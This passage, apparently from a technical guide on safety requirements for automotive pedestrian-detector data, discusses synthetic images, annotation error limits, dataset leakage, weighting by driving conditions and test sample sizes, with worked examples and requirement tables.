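Hawkins's team filled the gap in heavy-rain data with synthetic images. The team used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checked random samples of the AI's output for relevance and accuracy. This approach is attractive because the original image's labels usually still apply and teams don't have to wait for bad weather. But the number of synthetic images is weak evidence of coverage, because even the best generated images helped less than real ones in night-time experiments by George and colleagues.

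Synthetic images can close a row about development data if the detector then meets its limit on real images of the condition. The verification data therefore have to be real, though fewer images are needed. If the same generator supplies both sets, the detector may learn the generator's version of rain and pass a test on it. Hawkins allows synthetic verification images where real ones are unobtainable, but the test then measures how the detector responds to the artificial effect, and its performance in real rain is still unknown.

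Rain also changes more than the appearance of a scene. In Patel and Jung's data, the share of detections that were wrong rose from 33 percent in clear weather to 42 percent in rain, although one of the detector's uncertainty measures separated right from wrong detections about equally well in both. The rain scenes also had different locations and traffic, so the researchers do not claim that rain caused the change. Their detector used laser scanners, but the same difficulty applies to camera images, because a generator that adds rain to a dry street scene keeps the traffic of a dry day.

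Synthetic scenes are more reliable for finding problems than for showing that there are none. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* describes a search that uses a text-to-image model to produce examples of rare combinations and looks for those a classifier gets wrong. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) places obstacles in a simulator and treats a scenario as a triggering condition if running it makes the vehicle violate a safety constraint. The simulator's layouts can represent clutter, narrow passages and hidden objects. The framework describes scenes by object positions, not realistic images, so the layouts are a poor substitute for photographs of wet glass. A failure that either method finds is a good reason to collect real examples.

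If a team cannot obtain real images of a condition, its row should stay open. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team must then report that the detector meets its requirements for only part of its range of inputs, and the vehicle's designers can restrict the ODD. Hawkins gives the example of a system allowed to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car must then detect when the fog is too thick, and the team must also allow for errors in that detection.

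## Labelling defects: setting and checking limits on annotation error

Real images of a rare condition can close a coverage row only if their labels are right, and annotators make most of their mistakes on difficult images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four public datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) and found that the objects annotators had missed were mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together. A team therefore needs limits on annotation error as well as counts of images. LAB-1, the row for half-hidden pedestrians, still has the placeholder *L* for that limit.

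### Four defects and their effects

The table separates four labelling defects. LAB-1 and LAB-2 are the rows already described, and LAB-3 and LAB-4 are new.

| Defect | Example | Effect of development labels | Effect of verification labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object (LAB-1) | A woman behind a parked car has no label | The detector learns to treat people like her as background | A miss goes unrecorded, and a correct detection counts as a false alarm |
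| Imprecise box (LAB-2) | A box includes a strip of pavement | The detector draws boxes of the wrong size | Position errors look smaller or larger than they are |
| Wrong class (LAB-3) | A man pushing a bicycle has the label "cyclist" | The detector reports such people as cyclists | A correct answer counts as a miss, and the same mistake counts as correct |
| Inconsistent rule (LAB-4) | Some annotators label a person whose legs show beneath a van, and others do not | The detector reports such people with low confidence | The miss rate depends on who labelled the images |

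An inconsistent rule does damage even if every annotator works carefully. Suppose annotators label half-hidden people in a share *q* of cases, and nothing in the images indicates which cases. If the detector gives such people a confidence *c*, its average loss on them, using the common cross-entropy loss, is

−*q* ln *c* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *c*)

which is lowest when *c* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.4 and the car ignores detections with a confidence below 0.5, a detector that has learned its data perfectly will report none of these people. More images labelled the same way would not help. *Label Convergence* (2024) accordingly treats contradictory annotations as an upper bound on a detector's performance.

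Annotators can apply labelling rules inconsistently because the rules are vague or have not been read. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. One expert could not tell from the rules whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter. Another argued that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of instructions. A third said that annotators often do not know what the labels are for and believe they would label better if they knew.

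A precise limit does not necessarily lead annotators to apply a rule consistently. Abbaspour and colleagues give a sample requirement that annotated pedestrians be at most 70 percent hidden, and test it with values of 69.9 and 70.1 percent. Nobody can judge occlusion that finely by eye. If one annotator estimates 65 percent and another 75, they will disagree about whether the same pedestrian is within the limit. It is safer to label everyone who is visible at all and record the hidden share in broad bands, because the team can exclude a band later but cannot recover people whom nobody labelled.

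### How missing labels hide misses

Suppose the verification data show 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 25 have no label. The detector misses 60 of the 1,000, including 20 of the unlabelled ones.

| | Found | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 935 | 40 | 975 |
| Unlabelled | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All pedestrians | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The test covers only the labelled people, so the measured miss rate is 40/975, or 4.1 percent. The true rate is 6 percent, so with a limit of 5 percent the detector passes a test it should fail.

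Missing labels alone do not cause this. If the detector had missed unlabelled people as rarely as labelled ones, the measured rate would have been right. But it missed 80 percent of the unlabelled people, because a person who is small or half-hidden is hard for annotators and detectors alike. If *u* is the share of pedestrians without labels, *m* the measured miss rate and *a* the miss rate among the unlabelled, then

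true miss rate = *m*(1 − *u*) + *a* × *u*

The team does not know *a*, so it should assume the worst, that the detector misses every unlabelled person. The true rate is then certain to stay within a limit *T* only if

*u* ≤ (*T* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

For a limit of 5 percent and a measured rate of 4 percent, *u* can be at most 1.04 percent, which sets *L* in LAB-1 at 10 in 1,000. For a measured rate of 4.9 percent, *L* falls to 1 in 1,000, so a detector closer to its limit needs more accurate verification labels.

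One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that annotation companies wanted 95 percent accuracy. If all the errors were unlabelled pedestrians, a test would omit 50 in every 1,000 pedestrians, and only a detector with no recorded misses could be shown to meet the 5 percent limit on missed pedestrians. Wrong classes count toward the same error allowance, because a pedestrian labelled "cyclist" is also left out of a test on pedestrians.

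### Error rates in driving datasets

Two of the datasets that Penquitt and colleagues relabelled, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. Annotators marked every object they could find with a point, in three rounds so that later annotators could add what earlier ones had missed. Others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people then voted on the class of each. The table gives the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the number of original labels.

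| Dataset | Objects counted | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | All, with at least 50% agreement | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI | At least 40 pixels tall, with at least 80% agreement | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | All, with at least 50% agreement | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | At least 40 pixels tall, with at least 80% agreement | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

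Part of KITTI's 57.4 percent comes from a difference in labelling rules. Its makers left objects unlabelled in regions they marked "don't care", while the new labels include those objects. The wrong-class figure for Cityscapes is probably too low, because experts who checked a sample of the original labels estimated the rate at 2.4 percent, plus or minus 1.9 points.

Even the stricter figures for missing objects exceed the 1 percent derived above, although Cityscapes was labelled carefully. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image, and that 30 images were labelled twice by different annotators as a check. Both sets of labels went through the same quality control, so both could contain any type of error not caught by it.

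Error rates also depend heavily on which objects are counted. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) examined only pedestrians, in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original labels. Among people at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions, it found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes. Requiring 40 pixels and 80 percent agreement reduced the missing pedestrians to 42, and dropping the size and region conditions raised them to 683. Relative to the original labels, an annotation company could therefore report 5 percent or 76 percent missing for the same images.

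The team should derive the size cut-off from the vehicle's task. With the focal length of 1,400 pixels assumed earlier for the car at the crossing, a child 1.1 metres tall appears 31 pixels tall at 50 metres. A 40-pixel cut-off would leave that child out of the error count beyond 39 metres.

### What the errors do to a detector

In *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 598 KITTI images with human labels and used it to label several thousand more. They then trained a second detector on both sets, removing one type of error from the machine labels at a time.

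| Machine labels used in training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 47.16% |
| All | 48.45% |
| Without badly placed boxes | 52.21% |
| Without false detections | 48.95% |
| Without images that had missed objects | 47.47% |

Box errors did the most harm here. The last result does not show that missing labels are harmless, because removing those images cut the training set from 5,866 images to 2,668. Box quality mattered less on BDD100K, another driving dataset, where the machine labels missed 64 percent of objects. Removing badly placed boxes there raised the score only from 13.46 to 13.59 percent. Sbeyti and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about missing labels, with one reporting a steep decline in performance and two reporting that detectors still performed well. Sbeyti and colleagues' own results suggest that the effect depends on the class of the missing objects.

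The amount of labelling error also matters. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) tested a model that assigns a class to each point from a laser scanner. Label noise of 2 to 5 percent had a marginal effect, but 10 percent lowered the score from 58.06 to 32.99 percent. These thresholds may not apply to bounding boxes in camera images, because the task is different.

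A model can also learn consistent errors in its labels. In *3D Annotation Of Arbitrary Objects In The Wild* (2021), the labels for scooters consistently lacked small details. They scored 0.81 for overlap with the correct outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model trained on them scored 0.63. Scooters were the only category in which the model did much worse than its labels.

Penquitt and colleagues tested several detectors on the original and the corrected labels to see how much errors in test labels shift the scores. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR had been fine-tuned on each dataset, while Grounding DINO finds objects from a text description.

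| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, corrected | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7% | 26.7% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5% | 27.3% | 38.2% | 42.5% |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 43.8% |

Much of the fall on KITTI probably comes from the "don't care" regions, where the fine-tuned detectors had learned to report nothing. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors is largely stable across the four datasets, although on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from far behind the other two detectors to ahead of them. Faulty labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between similar models. A safety limit, however, depends on the absolute value, which changed by at least four points in every comparison in the table.

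### Why a random audit can pass bad labels

An audit relabels a sample and compares the new labels with the originals. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them half-hidden by parked cars, and annotators left out 60 of those 200 but labelled everyone else correctly. Overall, 0.6 percent of labels are missing, which is within the 1 percent limit. A random audit of 500 pedestrians would include about ten half-hidden people and find about three errors, so the dataset would pass. An audit of the half-hidden group alone would find 30 percent of labels missing.

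Auditors cannot select that group from the labels, because the people they are looking for are unlabelled. They have to choose images by scene instead, such as streets lined with parked cars, and search each image completely. Abbaspour and colleagues test whether a dataset is "fully annotated" by comparing the number of annotated images with the total, but this test could miss unlabelled people because an image with one label for five pedestrians could count as annotated.

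The audit should also include work from every annotator. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes box errors to fatigue, which would make them depend on the annotator rather than the image. This is the paper's explanation, not a measured result, but allowing for it takes little effort. If one of fifty annotators misreads a rule, a random sample of 500 labels would include only about ten of that person's labels.

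A larger random sample would not expose an error that the auditors share. If the rules say to ignore people on scooters, a second annotator following them will agree with the first. Saeeda and colleagues heard of annotators who trusted an automatic tool so much that they "rubber-stamped" its labels. Auditors can make the same mistake when they review existing labels instead of starting afresh. Penquitt and colleagues asked people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the share of votes for that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6 for Cityscapes, but not for KITTI. An independent audit therefore needs people from outside the labelling team who work without seeing the existing labels and check the rules against the safety requirement. A laser scanner can also help by showing a person-sized object where the image has no label.

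### What automated checks find and overlook

Label-checking software runs a detector over the images and flags places where its output differs from the labels, so that people review only those places. In Penquitt and colleagues' study of KITTI pedestrians, this method found hundreds of errors in less time than annotators would need just to draw the boxes.

The software can flag a missing person only if its detector finds that person. Of 330 errors in the KITTI pedestrian labels, at most 186 could be found from one detector's proposals and 260 from another's. Lowering the detection threshold finds more errors but soon produces too many false flags to be useful. When Penquitt and colleagues flagged every detection that matched no label in Cityscapes, they caught more than 99 percent of the errors, but they raised roughly 150 flags per image and only 1.5 percent of the flags were real errors.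 Ranking the flags by the detector's confidence worked better than three specialised methods, but at its best balance between finding errors and avoiding false flags, it found 44 percent of the errors, and 28 percent of its flags were correct.

The choice of detector for checking labels matters most in verification data. Suppose the team in the worked example uses the detector under test, which finds 5 of the 25 unlabelled pedestrians, and reviewers add their labels. The measured miss rate becomes 40/980, which is slightly lower than before but still rounds to 4.1 percent, and all 20 hidden misses remain. The check has corrected only the label errors that counted against the detector. A different detector would do better, particularly one that uses another sensor.

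Specialised checkers may improve. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that a checker trained on simulated errors beat existing methods on both simulated and real errors. But Penquitt and colleagues found that methods that performed well on simulated errors struggled with real ones, so a team should measure a checker's recall on errors found in the team's own blind audit.

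### Settling disagreements and writing the requirement

Settling annotator disagreements by majority vote is risky in verification data, because a person whom only five of eleven annotators recognise is left out of the test, and such people are often the ones a detector misses. If the team keeps every doubtful object instead, a shadow that the detector rightly ignored may be counted as a missed person. The team can report the miss rate under both labelling rules.

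Better questions also reduce disagreement. Penquitt and colleagues found on KITTI that asking 11 people "Is it a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds per box in total but introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, with extra votes on contested cases, gave more reliable answers. The most thorough version took 125 seconds per box, plus 104 seconds to locate the person and draw the box. At that rate, 10,000 pedestrians would take about 640 hours and a million would take more than 63,000 hours, so the method suits verification data better than development data.

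For the car at the crossing, the requirement on verification labels could read:

The limits apply separately to pedestrians who are more than half hidden, pedestrians 40 to 60 metres away, and children. In each group, among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, no more than 10 in 1,000 may lack a label or have the wrong class, and no more than 20 in 1,000 boxes may exceed the 10 percent size tolerance or cut off part of the person. Two annotators working separately must agree on whether to label a person in at least 97 percent of cases. Auditors from outside the labelling team choose images by scene, include work from every annotator, and label each image completely without seeing the existing labels. Eleven annotators vote on each object. If between three and eight of them call it a pedestrian, eleven more examine it along with the neighbouring frames. If between a quarter and three quarters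 of the combined votes are for a pedestrian, the object is contested. The detector must meet its miss-rate limit both with and without the contested objects.

Only the limit of 10 comes from the calculation above. The other numbers are illustrative, and the team would have to derive the box limit from the permitted position error. Neighbouring frames help because a pedestrian half-hidden in one frame is often in full view a second later. By the zero-failure formula, an audit supports a 1 percent limit only if it checks at least 299 independent pedestrians in each group and finds no errors.

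The trace should link the limit of 10 to the detector's measured miss rate. If a retrained detector's measured miss rate is 4.5 percent instead of 4, the limit falls to 5, and labels that were good enough for the old version may not be for the new one. When a group fails its audit, the team has to find the rule or annotator responsible and relabel the whole group, because the same error also affects the images that nobody sampled.

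## Representativeness defects: test data that can support a claim about real use

Correct labels give the right miss rate for the images in a test. The same rate holds on the road only if those images resemble what the car will meet, and if the detector has not already trained on them or on something close to them. When driving divides into conditions such as day and night, a sum shows where a test can go wrong:

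miss rate in use = sum over all conditions of (share of encounters in the condition) × (miss rate in the condition)

Engineers can correct for the wrong mix of conditions in the test data by reweighting the results. They need different images if the miss rates are wrong because the camera or country differed from real use, or because the detector was trained on images of the same streets.

### A different camera, country or population

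REP-1 dealt with a camera of the wrong resolution. The wrong mounting height can be as harmful. On a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian at distance *Z* appear

*y* = *f* × *C* / *Z*

pixels below the horizon, where *C* is the height of the camera and *f* its focal length in pixels. A detector that trains at one height can learn to read distance from *y*. Suppose a van collected the images with its camera 1.8 metres above the road, and the production car's camera sits at 1.4 metres. A pedestrian 50 metres from the car then appears where a pedestrian 64 metres away would appear in the van's images, and the car may brake late.

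Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from a single camera, using scenes from the CARLA driving simulator at several camera heights. The detectors performed poorly at heights they had not trained on, mainly because their distance estimates were wrong. As the camera height changed, the average error moved in opposite directions for distances that a network estimated directly and distances calculated from the ground. Averaging the two estimates improved results at new heights by more than 45 percent in simulation, but the size of the effect on real roads is uncertain. A team whose detector averages the estimates in this way might accept a looser limit on camera height, provided that the trace records why.

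A change of country can reduce detector performance more, but its effect is harder to isolate. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports training YOLOv7 from scratch on KITTI, from Germany, and testing it on BDD100K, from the United States. The mean average precision was 11.1 percent, 56.2 points below the score for training and testing within one dataset. The two datasets also differ in their cameras and labelling rules. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) notes that such scores mix changes in appearance with changes in categories. A detector can label an object sensibly and still score lower because the other dataset names or divides objects differently. A team should relabel a sample of the foreign images under its own rules before attributing the drop to the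 country.

The right test also depends on the claim. For each regional test, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) excludes from training the region's own dataset and any images of that region in the other datasets. This shows how a model performs in a country that was absent from its training data. A manufacturer that already collects data in Germany instead needs to know how the detector performs on German streets that were not in its training data.

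People differ within a country too. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that several pedestrian detectors missed people standing with their legs together significantly more often than those with their legs apart, and people seen from the side more often than those seen from the front or back. People with their legs together are often waiting at a crossing or traffic light. The car in the crossing example has to stop for people within a metre of the crossing, so a test made up mainly of people in mid-stride would understate how often the car misses people it should stop for.

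| Field | Camera height | Country | Waiting pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | REP-2 | REP-3 | REP-4 |
| Pipeline step | Collect data | Collect data requests | Collect data requests |
| Defect | All images come from a camera 1.8 metres above the road, but the production camera is at 1.4 metres | Verification data contain no images from Poland, where the car is on sale | Nearly all pedestrians in the verification data are walking |
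| Condition | A pedestrian is 50 metres ahead | A pedestrian crosses a Polish street | Somebody stands still at the kerb, waiting to cross |
| Effect on the detector | Places people too far away | None, but its miss rate in Poland is unknown | None, but the test understates the miss rate |
| Effect on the vehicle | Brakes late | May not brake | May not stop for the person |
| Severity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
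| How it would be noticed | The production car drives towards dummies at measured distances | Count of encounters by country | Separate miss rates for standing and walking people |
| Data requirement | The camera is between 1.33 and 1.47 metres above the road in every image | At least *N* encounters in each country of sale | At least *N* encounters with people standing still within a metre of a crossing |
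| Evidence | Mounting records; distance error on the production car | Count and miss rate by country | Count and miss rate by pose |

The range in REP-2 limits the distance error from camera height to about 5 percent, by the formula above. REP-2 applies to both development and verification data because the van may have supplied both.

### Leakage between training and test data

The simplest case of leakage is a file that appears in both the training and test data. *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that a routine check of a public traffic dataset found 44 of the 50 test frames, with their labels, in the released training and validation data.

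Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much a detector's score rises as more test images also appear in its training data. They trained YOLOv7 on five driving sequences from Cirrus, a dataset from Volvo Cars, and tested it on two others. Then they copied a growing share of the 1,790 test images into the training data, replacing an equal number of training images each time. The mean average precision was 0.486 with no copies, 0.595 with a tenth of the test images copied, 0.701 with a fifth and 0.835 with all of them.

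Similar frames probably have a smaller effect than exact copies, but they are much easier to miss. The same researchers split KITTI's 7,481 labelled images in file order, 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, and compared the two parts by perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes slightly. The training and test images had identical hashes in 851 pairs, and more than 27,000 pairs were within the usual threshold for similar images. The Cirrus split, which kept whole sequences apart, had 47 such pairs.

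Another proposed test uses deliberate leakage. If copying the first or second tenth of the test images into the training set raises the score by 5 percent or less, the split has probably leaked already. KITTI fits this pattern, but its score started at 0.852, so a 22 percent rise, like the one on Cirrus after the first tenth was copied, would have exceeded the maximum of 1. An easy dataset without any leakage would give the same signal. Comparing the training and test images directly is more convincing.

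Random splits are a common cause of leakage in industry. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) interviewed ten practitioners at a car manufacturer, one of whom recalled pooling the images from all vehicles and splitting them at random. The six who worked on implementation had all encountered leakage, and those who encountered it in industry had caught it well before production. A system design engineer said that they did not consider leakage because it can arise only during implementation. If people in that role write the data requirements, they may leave out a requirement for independence. Another engineer had found drives along one street in opposite directions, whose images look different although they show the same place. Comparing image hashes would not catch these, but comparing GPS positions would.

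#### The same streets

Training and test data from different drives can still cover the same places, because collection cars return to the same roads. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets that many research groups use to train software to map the lanes, road edges and crossings around a car. They re-split both datasets so that training and test data came from different places, then trained and tested several mapping models, including MapTRv2, on the old and new splits.

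| Dataset | Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original split | Same, clean split | MapTRv2 score, original split | MapTRv2 score, clean split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 85.5% | 1.1% | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2 | 41.9% | 0.0% | 65.3 | 55.2 |

On the original split, a model drew road edges that no camera could see at that moment, apparently because it had learned to recognise the place and reproduce its memorised map. Further evidence is that training MapTRv2 on about four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the clean one.

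A new split also changes which scenes are in the test, so some of the drop in score could come from harder scenes. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) avoids retraining by sorting the original nuScenes validation samples by how much their surroundings overlap with the training area. The score was 87.2 for the 5,295 samples mostly inside that area and 54.0 for the 283 mostly outside it. Because 88 percent of the validation samples are in the first group, the overall score is almost no evidence of performance on new streets.

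The most careful comparison is by Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They used NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that scores the path a driving model plans in recorded scenes. In its standard split, 89.6 percent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on that split and once on a split by district, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either version had trained on. Out of 100 points, the three models with cameras or laser scanners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training by district, against 1.5 for a model without sensors. The loss was concentrated in places that the standard training data covered. For example, DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a drive in that data had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere. When they instead tested each version on its own test set,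 the three models fell by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, so comparing scores from different test sets can hide leakage as well as exaggerate it.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, dispute that models overfit to locations. According to Poh and colleagues, Löwens and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data and found no drop on a benchmark that includes artificially rendered views. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. The disagreement over rendered views is unresolved, but the main experiment by Löwens and colleagues is itself a reason to keep training and test streets separate. They replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives within 20 metres, and it scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras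 and 72.9 with neither input. The planner could not see the current traffic, and it needed training drives on the test streets to score this close to the camera version.

A pedestrian detector should gain less from familiar streets than a mapping model does, because pedestrians move. Lilja and colleagues describe the original, time-based splits as fair for detecting objects such as vehicles, but Poh and colleagues report a drop in detection scores after a clean split of nuScenes. SparseDrive, which detects objects and draws maps, scored 22 percent lower on detection (0.328 instead of 0.418) and 59 percent lower on mapping. The two detection scores come from different test scenes, so the true effect could be smaller. One plausible mechanism is that a detector learns which posts and bins on a particular street are not people.

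| Field | Neighbouring frames | Same streets |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | REP-5 | REP-6 |
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data | Collect data |
| Defect | Frames from one drive appear in both development and verification data | Verification drives follow streets that appear in the development data |
| Condition | Any encounter on a drive that the detector did not train on | Any encounter on a street that the detector did not train on |
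| Effect on the detector | None, but the test understates its miss rate | None, but the test understates its miss rate |
| Effect on the vehicle | Misses more people than the release decision assumed | As for REP-5 |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | Comparison of drive identifiers and image hashes | Map of the GPS positions of both datasets |
| Data requirement | No drive supplies both datasets, and no pair of images across them is a near copy | No verification encounter is within 100 metres of a development drive, in either direction |
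| Evidence | List of drives; reviewed list of similar pairs | Distance from each verification encounter to the nearest development drive; miss rate on new streets |

The 100 metres is illustrative. Poh and colleagues found that the planners they tested gained most from familiar places within 2 metres of a training drive, and that the advantage was indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres, but a camera sees much further than that. *BhopalMLS* (2026), which documents a laser-scanner dataset from an Indian city, reports that 35.0 percent of its test route lay within 5 metres of a training route, while 49.8 percent of the area observed in the test also appeared in training. A pedestrian detector might use the buildings behind a crossing, so the wider distance is safer until somebody measures the effect.

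Independence can conflict with coverage. If a dataset contains one tunnel, placing it in the verification data leaves none for training the detector. Lilja and colleagues drew their regions by hand to keep weather, time of day and types of neighbourhood in proportion, but even a careful division can shift the mix. In the split by Poh and colleagues, the share of Las Vegas in the test data rose from 33.5 to 55.6 percent. A team collecting its own data can avoid this conflict by requesting data from a second tunnel. Some overlap may remain, as in *OmniHD-Scenes* (2024), which reports that 93.33 percent of its splits have none. The team can then give separate results for the overlapping part.

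### Even numbers or real frequencies

Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at night, and 90 percent of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day. A test with equal numbers of day and night encounters gives a miss rate of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5 percent. A test with the same mix as real use gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 percent.

The second figure is the right estimate of how many pedestrians the car will miss overall, but like Pedestron's overall rate earlier, it does not show that the detector exceeds a 5 percent limit at night. This detector fails the even test, but one that missed 1 percent by day and 8.5 percent at night would pass, with an average of 4.75 percent. Only the separate night result shows that both detectors exceed the limit at night.

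Balance and representativeness conflict only if one number has to serve both purposes. Development data can be balanced so that training does not neglect rare conditions, and the earlier requirement for equal numbers of each traffic sign applies there. For verification data, the team should collect enough encounters in each condition to judge that condition against its own limit. It can then calculate the overall rate by weighting each condition's rate by its share of real use. If 600 encounters are collected in the real proportions, only 60 are at night. If the detector misses nobody, that is about enough to show that the night miss rate is below 5 percent. Dividing the 600 equally between day and night gives 300 at night, enough for a 1 percent limit, and the weighted overall rate still describes real use.

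Reweighting assumes that the test set has images from every condition and that the images within each condition are typical of it. The team has to check both assumptions. If the night encounters all come from lit city centres, the 10 percent applies only there, and multiplying it by the share of night driving gives the wrong total.

The weights should be shares of encounters, not of driving time. If a tenth of driving happens at night, but a car meets a third as many pedestrians per hour at night as by day, night accounts for 3.6 percent of encounters and the overall miss rate is 1.3 percent. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), ISO 21448 similarly requires engineers to separate how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the car is in a scenario where the hazard can cause harm, and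 to allow for any dependence between them. If people stay at home in dense fog, for example, multiplying the frequency of fog by the average frequency of pedestrians would overestimate how often the two coincide.

Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, propose to estimate such frequencies from production cars. Software would reduce each recorded drive to a sequence of manoeuvres with measured speeds and positions, and engineers could derive the distributions from these sequences. Their paper outlines the project but does not settle how to represent the dependences between the variables.

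This approach works less well for pedestrians, because a car can count only the people it detects. In the example, a true night share of 10 percent would appear in the records as 9.2 percent. If the detector missed half the people at night, the share would appear as 5.3 percent. The worse the detector performs in a condition, the more its records understate that condition's share. The counts should therefore come from a second sensor or from people watching the video.

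| Field | Wrong frequencies |
|---|---|
| Identifier | REP-7 |
| Pipeline step | Validate model |
| Defect | Half of the verification encounters are at night, compared with a tenth in use, and the report gives only an overall miss rate |
| Condition | A pedestrian crosses at night |
| Effect on the detector | None, but the overall figure describes neither night driving nor real use |
| Effect on the vehicle | May not brake at night, although the test passed |
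| Severity | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | Comparison of the shares in the verification data with an independent count from real roads |
| Data requirement | Every verification encounter has a tag for each condition that has its own limit, and the share of each condition in use is on record with its source |
| Evidence | Miss rate for each condition; overall rate calculated with the recorded shares |

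Test images chosen for their difficulty must be left out of the weighted sum. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, recommend adding images likely to expose defects and use a drop in measured performance to recognise useful additions. They tried this on a stop-sign recogniser and a component that finds railway tracks, and the scores fell as intended. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but its miss rate is not an estimate for any condition on the road.

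### How many encounters a test needs

A detector whose miss rate is exactly the limit *α* has a (1 − *α*)ⁿ chance of finding everybody in *n* independent encounters, which is the basis of the zero-failure formula used earlier. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 percent, which requires the 59 encounters already given for a 5 percent limit, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The required number is approximately three divided by the limit.

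Each encounter counts once, however many frames it fills, because its frames share the same person, place and light. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent observations is

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of frames, *k* the number of frames in each encounter and *ρ* the correlation between frames of the same encounter. Twenty encounters of 45 frames each give 900 frames. If *ρ* is 0.9, they are worth about 22 independent observations, and if it is 0.5, about 39. Either way, they would fall short of the 59 needed for a 5 percent limit.

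To count each encounter once, the team has to define a missed encounter. For the car at the crossing, any breach of the limit of one missed frame in five could count as a miss.

Encounters may also be related. Fifty-nine pedestrians on one rainy evening share the rain, the streets and perhaps a dirty lens, so they are better evidence about that evening than about rain in general. For this reason, Poh and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole drives. They drew drives at random from their data, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score, repeating this 2,000 times to see how much the score varied. A team can do the same when its encounters come from a limited number of drives, but if the test has no misses, resampling would show no variation and the team needs the formula instead.

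A test that allows some misses needs more encounters. These numbers follow from the binomial distribution, again with 95 percent confidence:

| Misses in the test | Limit 5% | Limit 1% | Limit 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

The smallest test is rarely the best choice, because a detector that meets the limit can still easily fail it. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit of 1 percent, has only a 22 percent chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 299 encounters. Its chance rises to about 57 percent if the test allows up to five misses in 1,049 encounters. A team that expects its detector to be only a little better than the limit should plan for a large test.

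A team should also choose its test plan before seeing any results. Suppose it tests 59 encounters against the 5 percent limit, records one miss, and then adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the table. A detector exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing is 7.5 percent instead of 5. Discarding the missed encounter as "unusual" is worse, since the test should measure unusual encounters too. If the team retrains the detector on the missed encounter, that encounter becomes development data, and the next test needs a new one in its place. One interviewee in the study of practitioners blamed leakage on constantly re-splitting the data, which leaves no valid test set.

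The verification data for each condition could therefore have this requirement:

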